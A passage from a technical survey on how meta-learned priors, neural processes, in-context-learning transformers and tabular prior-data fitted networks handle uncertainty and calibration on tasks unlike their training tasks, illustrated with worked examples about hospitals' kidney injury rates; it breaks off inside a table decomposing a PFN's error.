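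Their experiments also show that the shape of the learned prior matters. In one simulated six-action bandit, the rewards of some actions were strongly correlated. A version that learned both the averages and the correlations from 5,000 tasks came close to Thompson sampling with the right prior, while one that learned only the averages levelled off at a much lower reward.

Liu objects that total variation treats the whole environment as a black box. In reinforcement learning, Liu's divergence splits into separate parts for the starting state, the effects of actions on later states, and the rewards. If only the rewards change, only the reward part contributes, so the analyst can see which change loosens the guarantee. But any of these parts can be infinite, while total variation never exceeds 1.

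### The distance is usually unknown

All of these guarantees require a number for how similar the new task is to the training tasks, and the analyst rarely has one. *Learning with Limited Samples* (Chen, Jose and colleagues, 2022) describes the target task in meta-learning as unknown in advance, but expected to be similar to the tasks with data. The bounds take the degree of similarity as given, so the analyst has to find it some other way.

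Jose and colleagues note that statistical methods can estimate their shift terms from finite datasets. A company that already has data from many users in the new population can realistically do this, but a hospital that has just adopted a model is only one draw from the target distribution. If it records kidney injury in three of ten patients, that result is about 3.4 times as likely at a random transplant centre as at a random general hospital. This is weak evidence that the hospital is a transplant centre, and it gives almost no information about what share of future hospitals will be.

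Even an analyst who could always tell whether a new task was of a familiar kind would need many tasks to show that unfamiliar ones are rare. After one familiar task, the analyst could say with 95% confidence only that at most 95% of new tasks are unfamiliar. Bringing that limit below 10%, which corresponds to the guarantee of about 85% coverage, would take 29 familiar tasks in a row.

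## Do methods that meta-learn a prior become less certain on unfamiliar tasks?

Many meta-learning methods become less certain on unfamiliar inputs, such as a patient much older than the others in the data. But when a task is unfamiliar because the relation between inputs and outcomes is new, their uncertainty increases only slightly or not at all. Since their intervals may not widen on such tasks, not knowing how far a new task is from the earlier ones remains a problem.

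### How each method forms its uncertainty

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its mean function gives the forecast before any data arrive, and its kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. After the model has observed outcomes at inputs X, with noise variance σ², the variance of the function at a new input x is

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) · [k(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ · k(X, x)

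where I is the identity matrix. The first term is the prior variance and the second is the reduction due to the task's data. Far from the data, the second term approaches zero and the uncertainty returns to its prior level.

If the kernel is meta-learned, a neural network determines how far apart two inputs are. The Gaussian-process version of PACOH, the PAC-Bayes method described earlier, uses the kernel ½ · exp(−d²), where d is the distance between the network's outputs for the two inputs. Suppose a task has one observation, with a noise variance of 0.01. The standard deviation at a new input is 0.71 if its d from the observed input is 2, but only 0.14 if d is 0.1, however different the two inputs are. A network trained on a few tasks may place very different inputs close together, which keeps the intervals narrow where they should widen.

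The observed outcomes don't appear in the formula for v(x), so surprising data don't widen the intervals, just as in the normal model. *Transfer Bayesian Meta-learning via Weighted Free Energy Minimization* (2021) states that this approach assumes the new task is a random function from a Gaussian process with the same hyperparameters as the training tasks.

PACOH can become less certain after a surprising outcome because it learns several priors and averages their forecasts with equal weights. In the normal model with σ = 1 and one observation y, suppose two priors centred on 0 have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Their posterior means are 0.5y and 0.2y, so the gap between them grows as y moves away from 0. The standard deviation of the combined posterior rises from 0.59 at y = 0 to 1.61 at y = 10. However, the combined posterior mean at y = 10 is only 3.5, so a true mean near 10 would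 still be about four standard deviations away.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, and its uncertainty comes from differences between the predictions of networks drawn from the posterior. With a generic prior, weights that the task's data don't determine vary freely, so the predictions tend to differ at unfamiliar inputs. A meta-learned prior reduces this variation for weights that hardly changed between earlier tasks. If a new task requires different values for those weights, the networks may all make similar wrong predictions until there is enough data to outweigh the prior.

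For regression, ordinary MAML gives a single prediction with no measure of uncertainty. Bayesian MAML adapts several copies of the network to the new task, while probabilistic MAML draws the starting weights from a learned distribution before adapting them. Both measure uncertainty by how much the adapted networks disagree. Far from the new task's data, this disagreement depends largely on how the starting weights differ, and those weights were trained on familiar tasks.

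A neural process replaces the Bayesian calculation with a trained network. An encoder turns each observation into a vector and averages the vectors, and a decoder uses the average to output a mean and a standard deviation for each new input. Training fits the standard deviations to the training tasks, but nothing in the design makes them grow on a different task. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) point out in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* that the same parameters encode the prior and carry out the update. On an unfamiliar task, the update can therefore go wrong as well as the prior.

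### How well calibrated are they on familiar tasks?

Rothfuss and colleagues compared these families on regression problems with few training tasks. They checked each method at 20 probability levels. For example, when a model gives a 30% chance that the outcome will fall below a certain value, this should happen 30% of the time. The calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. The table shows it in percentage points, with the number of training tasks in brackets.

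| Method | Simulated functions (20) | X-ray laser (5) | Coma score (100) | Haematocrit (100) | Temperature sensors (36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, generic prior | 8.7 | 13.5 | 26.8 | 27.7 | 11.9 |
| Bayesian network, generic prior | 5.5 | 8.5 | 27.7 | 30.7 | 17.9 |
| Gaussian process, learned without a hyper-prior | 5.9 | 9.6 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 15.3 |
| Amit and Meir's method | 8.6 | 9.0 | 34.3 | 34.4 | 10.8 |
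| Bayesian MAML | 6.1 | 11.5 | 27.9 | 42.3 | 16.1 |
| Neural process | 5.7 | 13.1 | 29.9 | 31.9 | 21.0 |
| PACOH, Gaussian process | 5.6 | 3.8 | 26.2 | 29.6 | 9.8 |
| PACOH, Bayesian network | 4.6 | 2.7 | 26.7 | 30.2 | 6.7 |

PACOH's Bayesian network had a lower error on all five problems than the same kind of network with a generic prior. The gain was large for the laser and the temperature sensors, where the tasks were very similar, but one percentage point or less for the two intensive-care measurements, where each patient is a task.

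Some of the large errors for patients may be due to chance. If the experimenters computed the error separately for each patient, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average error of about 16 points with four test measurements. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the absolute size of the errors.

Meta-learning often made calibration worse. The neural process had a higher calibration error than the generic Bayesian network in all five problems, although some of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. Bayesian MAML was less well calibrated than the generic network in four of the five. The neural process's point forecasts were more accurate than the generic network's in all five. These methods had learned something useful from the earlier tasks, but their uncertainty didn't account for how few tasks there were.

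A Gaussian process prior learned without a hyper-prior can be too narrow for new tasks. The method maximises the marginal likelihood, which penalises priors that are too broad. If a flexible mean function fits a few training tasks closely, a narrow prior gets a high marginal likelihood even though it would be wrong for other tasks. In simulations, the method's forecasts were much more accurate on training tasks than on new ones, especially with fewer than 100 training tasks. PACOH's hyper-prior nearly eliminated this difference.

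PACOH also did best on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten letters. Each task used letters from one alphabet. With 30 training tasks and 20 test tasks, PACOH's ECE was 9.1%, compared with 13.5% for the generic network and 19.1% for Bayesian MAML.

In all these experiments, the test tasks came from the same source as the training tasks. The laser data consisted of nine tuning runs of one machine, five for training and four for testing. The sensor test was slightly harder because it used different sensors on later days, but they were in the same building as the training sensors. The results therefore show how well the methods handle new tasks from the training distribution, but not how well they handle tasks outside it.

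Rothfuss and colleagues did test a learned prior on a deliberately unusual task. The goal was to find peptides, short chains of amino acids, that bind strongly to a variant of an immune protein, which is a step in designing some vaccines. They learned the prior from five variants and tested it on the variant that was genetically most dissimilar. With this prior, a search of 813 candidates came close to the best possible result within ten tests, much faster than with a generic prior. But the experiment measured how strongly the chosen peptides bound, not calibration, and a prior that ranks peptides well can guide a search even if its intervals are wrong.

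### A prior that stays wide where data are missing

Later work by the same group found that PACOH could itself be badly overconfident. In *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*, Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues (2021) trained a simplified version with a single learned prior on ten simulated tasks of ten observations each. An optimisation algorithm had chosen the observed inputs, so the data did not cover the input range evenly. On a new task, PACOH's 95% intervals narrowed across the whole range, even far from the observed points, and mostly missed the true function. A Gaussian process with a generic prior instead gave intervals that were too wide.

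Their explanation is that PACOH's hyper-prior applies to the parameters of the neural networks that define the prior. Keeping these parameters small has no simple relation to the width of the resulting intervals, particularly at inputs without data. Their alternative, F-PACOH, regularises the forecasts directly. For each earlier task, it does the following:

1. It computes the marginal likelihood of the task's data under the current prior.
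2. It selects 20 inputs, some from the task's data and the others at random from the whole input range.
3. At these inputs, it computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned prior and a generic Gaussian process, which serves as a fallback.
4. It adjusts the learned prior to increase the marginal likelihood while keeping the divergence small.

The divergence has a weight of 1/√m + 1/(mnᵢ), where m is the number of tasks and nᵢ is the number of observations in task i, while the log marginal likelihood per observation has a weight of 1. The divergence's weight is about 0.33 for ten tasks of ten observations and 0.10 for 100 such tasks, so the fallback matters less as the number of tasks grows. The divergence penalises narrow priors. At a single input, a learned prior with the same mean as the fallback but a tenth of its standard deviation has a divergence of 1.8, and the divergence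 grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero.

In the simulated example, F-PACOH's intervals had close to the right coverage at all confidence levels, after both one and eight observations. F-PACOH also had significantly lower calibration errors than the other methods in most of the six optimisation problems, which included tuning machine-learning algorithms on new datasets.

Better calibration also improved the search for good solutions. Each method chose its next measurement using the upper end of its interval, so a method whose upper end is wrongly low in some region may never measure there. PACOH found fairly good solutions quickly but then stopped improving, while F-PACOH continued to improve. In a harder test, the methods solved ten related problems in sequence and learned a new prior after each one. F-PACOH was the only method that improved significantly as it solved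 more problems.

The new functions in these tests came from the same distribution as the training functions, and F-PACOH's design gives little reason to expect the same success on functions from outside that distribution. The fallback keeps the prior wide at inputs where no earlier task has data. Where earlier tasks have data and agree, the marginal likelihood dominates the objective and can narrow the prior. Suppose ten tasks each have one noise-free observation at the same input, and the observed values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the fallback has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a one-input version of the objective gives the learned prior a standard deviation of about 0.13. A new task with a value of 1 would be more than seven standard deviations from the prior mean.

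F-PACOH therefore protects mainly against unfamiliar inputs. Its uncertainty should be higher for a hospital that admits older patients than the others did, but may not be for one where a familiar drug has a different effect. The method also relies on random inputs to cover the whole range of possible inputs, and Rothfuss and colleagues don't expect it to work well for data with more than about 50 dimensions, such as images.

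### What a well-matched prior buys

Rochussen and Fortuin's Bayesian neural network process combines a neural process with a Bayesian neural network. For each layer, an inference network turns every observation into an estimate of what the layer should output, along with a noise level. The model then combines these estimates with the layer's Gaussian prior, using the exact formula for Bayesian linear regression. The prior's parameters are separate from those of the inference networks, so researchers can draw samples from the prior or use it with another inference method.

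For some families of functions, a prior learned from 100,000 simulated datasets from that family produced samples almost indistinguishable from the true functions. This accuracy is a disadvantage on novel tasks. In the sawtooth family, for example, every tooth was 0.75 wide. If the learned prior matches the family as closely as its samples suggest, it gives almost no probability to a function with teeth twice as wide.

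Rochussen and Fortuin then tested whether a good prior makes the method of inference unimportant. They gave six approximation methods either a learned prior or a generic one, and applied them to three families of simulated tasks and to rainfall in central Europe. The learned prior almost always improved the forecasts. It also produced more realistic samples of rainfall, whereas samples from the generic prior included negative amounts of rain. But even with the learned prior, the results varied considerably between approximation methods, so a poor approximation to the posterior can still give poor uncertainty when the prior is right.

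The rainfall test also shows the difference between missing data and a novel task. Each of the roughly 7,300 tasks was a map of rainfall at one time between 2010 and 2019. In the 16 test tasks, the experimenters removed all observations from Switzerland, and the model reported more uncertainty there, as it should. But its training maps had included Switzerland, so it was filling a gap in a familiar kind of map. The test doesn't show how the model would behave in a region with a different climate.

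When there are few training tasks, an analyst can use the separate prior parameters to limit overfitting by learning the prior for some weights and keeping a generic prior for the rest, starting with the earlier layers. Learning half of the prior worked best in one experiment, where the model learned from ten groups of mouse bone-marrow cells and predicted how specialised the cells in another group were.

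The second experiment had only two training tasks, predicting the age of abalones (sea snails) from their size and weight, one for males and one for females. The test task was to do the same for infants. Learning 80% of the prior worked best, while learning all of it led to clear overfitting, and the other neural processes also clearly overfit. This test is more demanding than a new task drawn from a large collection, because infants are a different population and the experimenters also withheld all labels from one region of the input space.

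Both experiments measured absolute errors and log predictive densities, but not calibration or coverage. The results therefore show that a partly generic prior can forecast better than a fully learned one, but not that its intervals are reliable. The best proportion of generic to learned prior also differed between the two problems, and an analyst with two earlier tasks has little evidence for choosing it.

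### Learning calibration itself

A method can train for calibration directly instead of relying on a prior to produce good uncertainty. Gradient-based training needs a smooth objective, but ECE changes abruptly when a prediction moves to another bin or its predicted class changes. *Meta-Calibration* (Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales, 2021) therefore replaces the bins and the measure of accuracy with smooth approximations.

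Their method alternates between two updates. The first trains an image or text classifier in the usual way, but with label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. With ten classes and a smoothing value of 0.05, the target is 95.5% for the correct class and 0.5% for each of the others. The second adjusts the amount of smoothing to reduce the approximate ECE on separate validation data.

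For one network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, this reduced ECE from 4.23% with ordinary training to 1.37%. Training with squared error instead of log loss did about as well, at 1.23%. The training, validation and test images all came from the same dataset, so the result concerns new images in a familiar task.

Analysts can apply the same idea to regression, for example by recalibrating a Gaussian process with a neural-network kernel on many earlier tasks. But recalibration can correct average coverage while leaving coverage very low on unusual tasks. For the analyst who estimated the prior's standard deviation as 0.5 instead of 1, making every interval 1.84 times as wide raises average coverage from 71% to 95%. But for a task three prior standard deviations from the mean, coverage is still below 0.01%, compared with 41% for an interval based on the right prior, because widening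 the intervals leaves their centres too close to the prior mean.

Bohdal and colleagues propose preparing a model for unfamiliar data by using validation data that differ from the training data, so that the smoothing is tuned for calibration under a shift. This requires either several training domains or a way to simulate representative shifts, for instance by altering images.

To be representative, a simulated shift has to match the real one in strength as well as type. Suppose the simulated shifts reduce a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 85%, and training lowers its average confidence on the shifted data to 85%. If a real shift reduces accuracy to 60% and confidence stays at 85%, the classifier is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Its confidence might fall under the stronger shift, but training included no examples of how far it should fall.

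## Do transformers follow Bayes' rule on tasks outside their training?

In a transformer that learns in context, as in a neural process, the same weights determine both the prior and the update. Researchers therefore have to infer from its forecasts whether it follows Bayes' rule. It usually comes close on tasks from its training distribution. On other tasks, some transformers fail in the same way as exact Bayesian inference, while others succeed where exact inference can't. Neither result shows that the uncertainty in their forecasts is right.

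### Why training leads towards the Bayesian answer

Suppose a transformer is trained on millions of the invented hospitals, whose rates of kidney injury follow the beta prior with parameters 4 and 36. For each hospital, it is given the outcomes of ten patients and forecasts the probability that the eleventh develops kidney injury. Among training hospitals with 3 cases in ten, 14% of the eleventh patients develop it, so a forecast of 14% minimises the log loss for these hospitals. This is also the posterior predictive probability, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into the network.

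The same argument works for any training distribution. Let D be the examples in the context, p(· | D) the Bayesian forecast under the training distribution, and q(· | D) the network's forecast. As Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, point out,

expected log loss of q = expected log loss of p + E[KL(p(· | D), q(· | D))]

The last term is zero only if the two forecasts agree, so the Bayesian forecast is the unique minimiser of the training loss.

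But the average in that term covers only the contexts that arise in training, weighted by their frequency. Under the beta prior, about one hospital in a million has exactly 9 cases in ten patients, and Bayes' rule gives a forecast of 26% for such a hospital. Forecasting 90% instead would raise a network's average loss by only about a millionth, and 90% might even be the better forecast if the hospital is of a new kind.

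The network must also be able to represent the Bayesian forecast. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) shows how a transformer could do this for a Gaussian process. Calculating the posterior mean and variance normally requires inverting a matrix, the same one for both, but an iterative method can approximate them without the inversion. It starts with an estimate of zero and repeatedly corrects it by a weighted sum of its errors on the examples. Attention computes weighted sums over the examples, so each attention layer can make one correction. The remaining error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. If each layer removes 30% of the remaining error, 12 layers leave 1.4% of the original error and 24 leave 0.02%. A small final network then converts the mean and variance into probabilities for a series of bins.

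This construction also suggests why unusually long contexts can cause errors. The method converges only if its corrections are small enough, and the more examples there are, the smaller the corrections must be. In the experiments, transformers that didn't normalise their attention weights failed on contexts longer than those in training. Those that did remained stable, but their errors grew with context length.

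### How close does a trained transformer get?

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) splits a transformer's expected squared error into two parts. The posterior variance is the error that would remain with the exact Bayesian forecast, and only more examples from the new task can reduce it. The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the transformer's forecast and the Bayesian one.

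They bound the gap for a simplified transformer that gives every example the same attention. Suppose it trains on N sequences of p examples, each from a newly drawn task. With the best choice of network size, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the gap is at most about

(pN)^(−2α/(d + 2α)) + 1/N

where d is one more than the number of input variables, and α, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the Bayesian forecast depends on the examples. Longer sequences reduce only the first term, so the number of tasks limits what training can achieve, as in the PAC-Bayes bounds. The first term can also shrink slowly. With α = 1, halving it takes four times as much data for one input variable but about 90 times as much for ten.

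Wakayama and Suzuki then trained ordinary transformers on a mixture of linear and non-linear regression tasks. The gap shrank as either N or p increased. After a few examples from a new task, the transformers' forecasts were close to those of a Bayesian who had been told the task type.

The gap in the theorem is an average over the training distribution, so a gap of 0.001 is compatible with a squared error of 1 on one task in a thousand. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a transformer follows Bayes' rule on every task, despite the title. A further theorem allows the distribution of inputs to shift, but not the distribution of tasks. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* warns against inferring from near-optimal performance on training tasks that a transformer performs Bayesian inference, or that it will match the Bayesian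 forecast elsewhere.

### Solving tasks that the prior excludes

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case in which a transformer departs from Bayes' rule. Each task was a linear function of eight inputs, with a weight for each, and the transformer received up to 16 noisy examples. The researchers drew a fixed list of tasks from a normal distribution, trained the transformer only on that list, and compared it with two Bayesian forecasters. The first used the list as its prior, so it averaged the listed tasks according to how well they fitted the examples. The second used the whole normal distribution, which makes it equivalent to ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks the weights towards zero.

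With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the forecaster with the list and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Training on more data from the same tasks made the transformer more like the forecaster with the list until the number of tasks passed a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, more data made it more like ridge regression, even though the forecaster with the list would have had a lower training loss.

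The "non-Bayesian" in the title therefore means that the transformer departed from the Bayesian answer for the prior given by the training list. It came close to the Bayesian answer for a different prior, the distribution from which the experimenters had drawn the list. The new tasks were not on the list, but they came from that distribution too.

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* uses a harder test, in which a whole region of tasks is missing from training. Each task is again a linear function, but now its ten weights form a vector of length 1, so the possible tasks make up the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks come from a cap on this sphere, which contains all vectors within a certain angle of a fixed direction. The experimenters trained 12 transformers on caps from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere), then gave them 50 examples from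 tasks at various angles.

Transformers trained on tasks from caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap but worse outside it. Those trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks opposite the centre of the cap. The threshold stayed near 120° when the experimenters varied the number of inputs or layers, but rose to about 135° with noisy outcomes. Similar shifts occurred in classification and non-linear regression.

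An exact Bayesian whose prior covers only the cap can't do this. At best, its posterior concentrates on the closest vector in the cap. The table shows the squared error this would give on the task directly opposite the cap's centre. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

| Angle of the cap | Share of the sphere covered | Squared error of the closest permitted task |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.7% | 3.4 |
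| 90° | 50% | 2.0 |
| 120° | 94% | 1.0 |
| 135° | 99.3% | 0.6 |

A transformer that succeeds on these tasks does so because it has not learned the exact Bayesian answer for its training distribution. Some of this ability appears with training caps well below 120°. On tasks from the opposite side of the sphere, transformers trained on caps of 45° or more predict better than the closest permitted task would, but not as well as they do inside the cap.

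A 120° cap leaves out only 6% of the sphere (middle column), which makes the result look less dramatic. But the share of tasks covered can't be the whole explanation, because in three dimensions the same cap leaves out 25% and the change still came at about 120°.

The number of training tasks also matters. In another 480 training runs with between 4 and 2,048 tasks, transformers trained on few tasks failed even on new tasks inside the cap. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap succeeded only inside it. Success on the opposite side required both many tasks and a wide cap.

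Training on wider caps also made the learned prior less useful. With few examples, transformers trained on narrow caps were more accurate inside their caps than ordinary least squares, which uses no prior. Those trained on wide caps performed about as well as least squares. They worked on every task partly because they had learned little prior knowledge that could be wrong.

### Failing in the same way as Bayes

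Feder and Urbanke provide a counterexample. They trained transformers to forecast sequences drawn from an alphabet of 64 symbols. Each symbol stood for a pair of parts, and each part followed its own Markov chain, meaning that its next value depended only on its current one. This structure makes learning much easier, because two chains with eight values each have 112 unknown probabilities, while an unrestricted chain with 64 symbols has 4,032.

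At test time, the experimenters scrambled the symbols so that the two parts were no longer independent. A Bayesian forecaster who knows only the training distribution keeps assuming they are independent, however long the sequence is. In the harder of two settings, this forecaster's log loss after 1,024 symbols was 2.299 bits per symbol higher than that of a forecaster who knew the true probabilities, and the transformer's was 2.309 bits higher. Both gave the actual next symbol about a fifth of its true probability, on geometric average.

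The transformer also followed Bayes' rule when the probabilities changed partway through a sequence, which never happened in training. The Bayesian forecaster treated symbols from before and after the change as evidence about a single unchanging source, and the transformer recovered from the change at about the same rate as the forecaster.

The results may differ because ruling out possibilities improves predictions more in some training setups than in others. Assuming independent parts greatly improves forecasts on every training sequence, so a transformer that ignored this structure would have a much higher loss. Knowing that a vector lies within a cap covering 94% of the sphere hardly helps, so training does little to discourage a method that works on the whole sphere. With thousands of separate tasks, memorising the list would help, but a general method may be easier for the network to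 learn. No experiment has tested this explanation across both settings.

If this is right, a transformer is most likely to keep a wrong assumption when that assumption was very useful on earlier tasks. For example, a transformer trained on data from hospitals where a drug was a reliable sign of severe illness might keep treating it as one at a hospital that prescribes the drug freely.

The designer can also change the training tasks. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) studies task distributions with heavy tails, which make extreme tasks more common. For a task six units from the centre, a standard normal prior has a density about 66 million times lower than at the centre. For a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, it is only 169 times lower, so overcoming the prior takes much less data. The paper's theory and experiments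 suggest that heavy tails help a transformer identify the right task after a shift, but make it generalise worse when training data is limited.

### What happens to the error bars?

A transformer that works outside its cap isn't using the posterior from its training distribution, so that posterior's guarantee of average coverage doesn't apply to it. The cap study doesn't establish which prior, if any, would produce the transformer's forecasts. Both that study and the one by Raventós and colleagues measured the squared error of point forecasts, which doesn't show whether stated uncertainty would be right.

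Two forecasters can agree on every point forecast in a test but disagree about the uncertainty. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, give an example with two unknown weights and a single observation showing that they sum to about 1. Under a normal prior, the most likely values are about 0.5 each. Under a prior that expects most weights to be zero, one weight is probably near 1 and the other near 0. Both posteriors have a mean of 0.5 for each weight. But if the next outcome depends on the difference between the weights, the forecast has a single peak at 0 under the normal prior and peaks near −1 and 1 under the other prior.

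A transformer can also learn to output a standard deviation along with its point forecast. As with a neural process, nothing in this training makes the standard deviation grow on a different kind of task. If normally distributed errors are four times as large there and the stated standard deviation stays the same, the 95% interval will contain the true value 38% of the time.

The transformers trained on wide caps might avoid this problem, because their errors were similar at all angles. If they had learned to output a standard deviation that suited the training tasks, that value would also be roughly right outside the cap. With narrower caps, the transformers' errors grow outside the cap, so a standard deviation suited to the training tasks would be too small there.

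*Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* provides more direct evidence from transformers that output both a mean and a standard deviation for linear regression tasks. The transformers handled a moderate shift in the task distribution if the training tasks were diverse enough, but they didn't necessarily match the Bayesian answer after the shift. This suggests that useful uncertainty estimates can carry over to somewhat different tasks, but how far they do has to be tested empirically.

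### Are the forecasts coherent?

Researchers can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with some prior without knowing what that prior is. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) considers a clinical trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company asks a language model to generate the other 50 results and uses them to decide whether to continue the trial. The order of the patients carries no information, so the forecast for patient 51 should equal the forecast for patient 100, averaged over everything the model might generate in between. This is called the martingale property.

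In the invented hospital with 3 cases in ten patients, the forecast for the eleventh patient is 14%. If that patient develops kidney injury, the forecast for the twelfth rises to 15.7%, and otherwise it falls to 13.7%. Weighted by their probabilities of 14% and 86%, these two forecasts average 14%. A forecaster that moved to 20% after a case and stayed at 14% otherwise would average 14.8%, so its estimate would drift upwards on average even if the only outcomes it received were sampled from its own forecasts.

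Falck and colleagues tested whether Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 follow Bayes' rule on simple simulated data. Given 50 yes-or-no outcomes, most models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 often failed. Failures were more common when the models generated 100. With normally distributed numbers, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the Bayesian reference in other settings.

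They also measured how much the estimated rate varied between generated continuations. In a Bayesian model, this spread roughly halves when the amount of data quadruples. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few observations. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the yes-or-no data, possibly because of its extra training to follow instructions. These models are several generations old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

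Even if a model passed the test, its uncertainty might not be trustworthy on a novel task, because the test can detect forecasts that no prior could produce but not a prior that is wrong for the task. For example, the beta prior satisfies the martingale property exactly, yet its intervals almost always miss the true rate at the hospital where that rate is 30%.

### Recovering the implicit prior

Aswadi and colleagues use generated sequences to recover the prior itself. For yes-or-no data, the method works as follows:

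1. Start with an empty context and let the transformer generate a long sequence.
2. Calculate the share of ones, which serves as one draw from the implicit prior over rates.
3. Repeat many times to obtain the whole prior.
4. Start with real observations instead of an empty context to obtain the implicit posterior.

Researchers trained a small transformer on sequences of ones and zeros whose rates of ones were spread evenly between 0 and 1. After 5 ones and 27 zeros, the posterior recovered from the model was close to the exact posterior, a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 28.

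For linear regression with only eight training tasks, the recovered prior matched those tasks, and the posterior did too when the transformer was given examples from one of them. But when it was given examples from a new task, the posterior matched neither the Bayesian answer for the eight tasks nor the Bayesian answer for the distribution they were drawn from. Either the transformer's uncertainty follows neither prior on new tasks, or the recovery method fails there, since it requires the generated sequences to be approximately exchangeable. Aswadi and colleagues couldn't tell which. In their two other kinds of task, with categorical data and Markov chains, the posteriors for new tasks still largely matched the Bayesian answer for the training tasks.

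Whether a transformer follows Bayes' rule on new tasks can also depend on how long it is trained. With 32 regression tasks in training, the transformer's predictions first approached the Bayesian answer for the broader task distribution, then moved towards the Bayesian answer for the 32 training tasks alone. Further training therefore fitted the model more closely to its training distribution but made it less suitable for new tasks.

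### Uncertainty that collapses when a model generalises

*A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (Qchohi and Rossi, 2026) measured uncertainty during grokking, when a network suddenly improves on new data long after it has fitted its training data. In each task, z was the remainder after dividing ax + by by a fixed number, and the transformer had to infer a and b from examples.

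They approximated a posterior over the network's weights and drew several sets of weights from it, each of which produces its own forecast. Epistemic uncertainty, the part due to lack of knowledge, is the entropy of the averaged forecast minus the average entropy of the individual forecasts. If two networks each give a different answer a 100% chance, epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit. If both give the same two answers a 50% chance each, it is zero, because the forecasts are identical even though each is uncertain about the outcome.

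Epistemic uncertainty dropped sharply when the transformer began to generalise. It was high with few training tasks and much lower with 256 or 512, when accuracy on new tasks with familiar inputs also became high. Two different approximations to the posterior gave this result. Because calculating this uncertainty doesn't require labelled data, Qchohi and Rossi propose using it to detect generalisation.

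This uncertainty is about which weights the network should have, while the posterior in the hospital example is about which task the network faces. As the context grew from one example to 32, accuracy rose steadily, but epistemic uncertainty rose before it fell. A Bayesian's uncertainty about the task would instead fall on average with every example.

Low epistemic uncertainty means only that the sampled networks make similar predictions, which can all be wrong, as with other Bayesian neural networks. The new tasks in this experiment used different values of a and b but followed the same kind of rule, so forecasts improved as uncertainty fell. On a task with a different kind of rule, uncertainty could be just as low even if the forecasts were worse.

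## How well calibrated are tabular models pretrained on synthetic tasks?

Tabular foundation models apply in-context learning to ordinary tables, such as patient records with one row per patient. Developers pretrain most of them on simulated tasks, and users then apply them to real ones. On public benchmark datasets, their 90% intervals contain close to 90% of outcomes. But most of these datasets are the kind the developers had in mind, so these results give limited evidence about unusual tasks.

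### Learning a prior from a simulator

Many of these models are prior-data fitted networks (PFNs). Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the training, which repeats four steps:

1. Draw a data-generating process at random from the prior, for example by drawing the weights of a small neural network.
2. Simulate a dataset from this process.
3. Hide the outcomes of some rows and have the PFN forecast them from the remaining rows.
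4. Adjust the PFN's weights to reduce its log loss on the hidden outcomes.

As with the transformers in the previous section, the loss is lowest when the forecasts equal the posterior predictive distribution under the simulator's prior. The trained network takes a real dataset as context and outputs forecasts in one pass.

Developers only need to sample from the prior, not write a formula for its probabilities, so they can use priors that would be impractical with other Bayesian methods. TabPFN, the best-known PFN, uses a prior built from structural causal models. Its simulator draws a random graph in which each node computes a value from other nodes and adds noise, then randomly chooses which nodes supply the inputs and the outcome.

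This training uses no real data. Real datasets, such as a hospital's patient records, are not generated by random graphs, so every one of them falls outside the task distribution behind the prior. The mismatch may be small, because a flexible simulator can produce tasks that closely resemble real ones. But the guarantee of correct average coverage applies to simulated tasks, and only tests on real data can show how much of it carries over.

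### Five sources of error

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, split a PFN's error on real tasks into five terms. They compare its log loss with that of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities in every task. If λ is the share of real tasks that the prior can generate, the difference is

excess loss = coverage + λ · (amortization + context + transport) + (1 − λ) · off-support

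"Coverage" here means how well the prior covers the real tasks, not how often intervals contain the true value. "Amortization" means doing the work of Bayesian inference once, during pretraining, instead of separately for each dataset.

Suppose half of the simulated hospitals have a kidney injury rate of 10% and half have a rate of 20%. Without data on local patients, the exact Bayesian forecast is 15%, but an imperfectly trained network gives 17%. Of the real hospitals, a fifth have a rate of 10%, three fifths have 20%, and a fifth have 30%, which the simulator never produces. The table shows how much each term adds to the excess loss, in thousandths.

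| Term | What it measures | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Divergence of real tasks from the closest tasks in the prior's support | 5.6 |
| Amortization | Divergence of the network's forecasts from exact Bayesian ones on simulated tasks | 1.2 |
| Context | Loss of an exact Bayesian forecaster on simulated tasks because the data don't fully identify the task | 8.0 |
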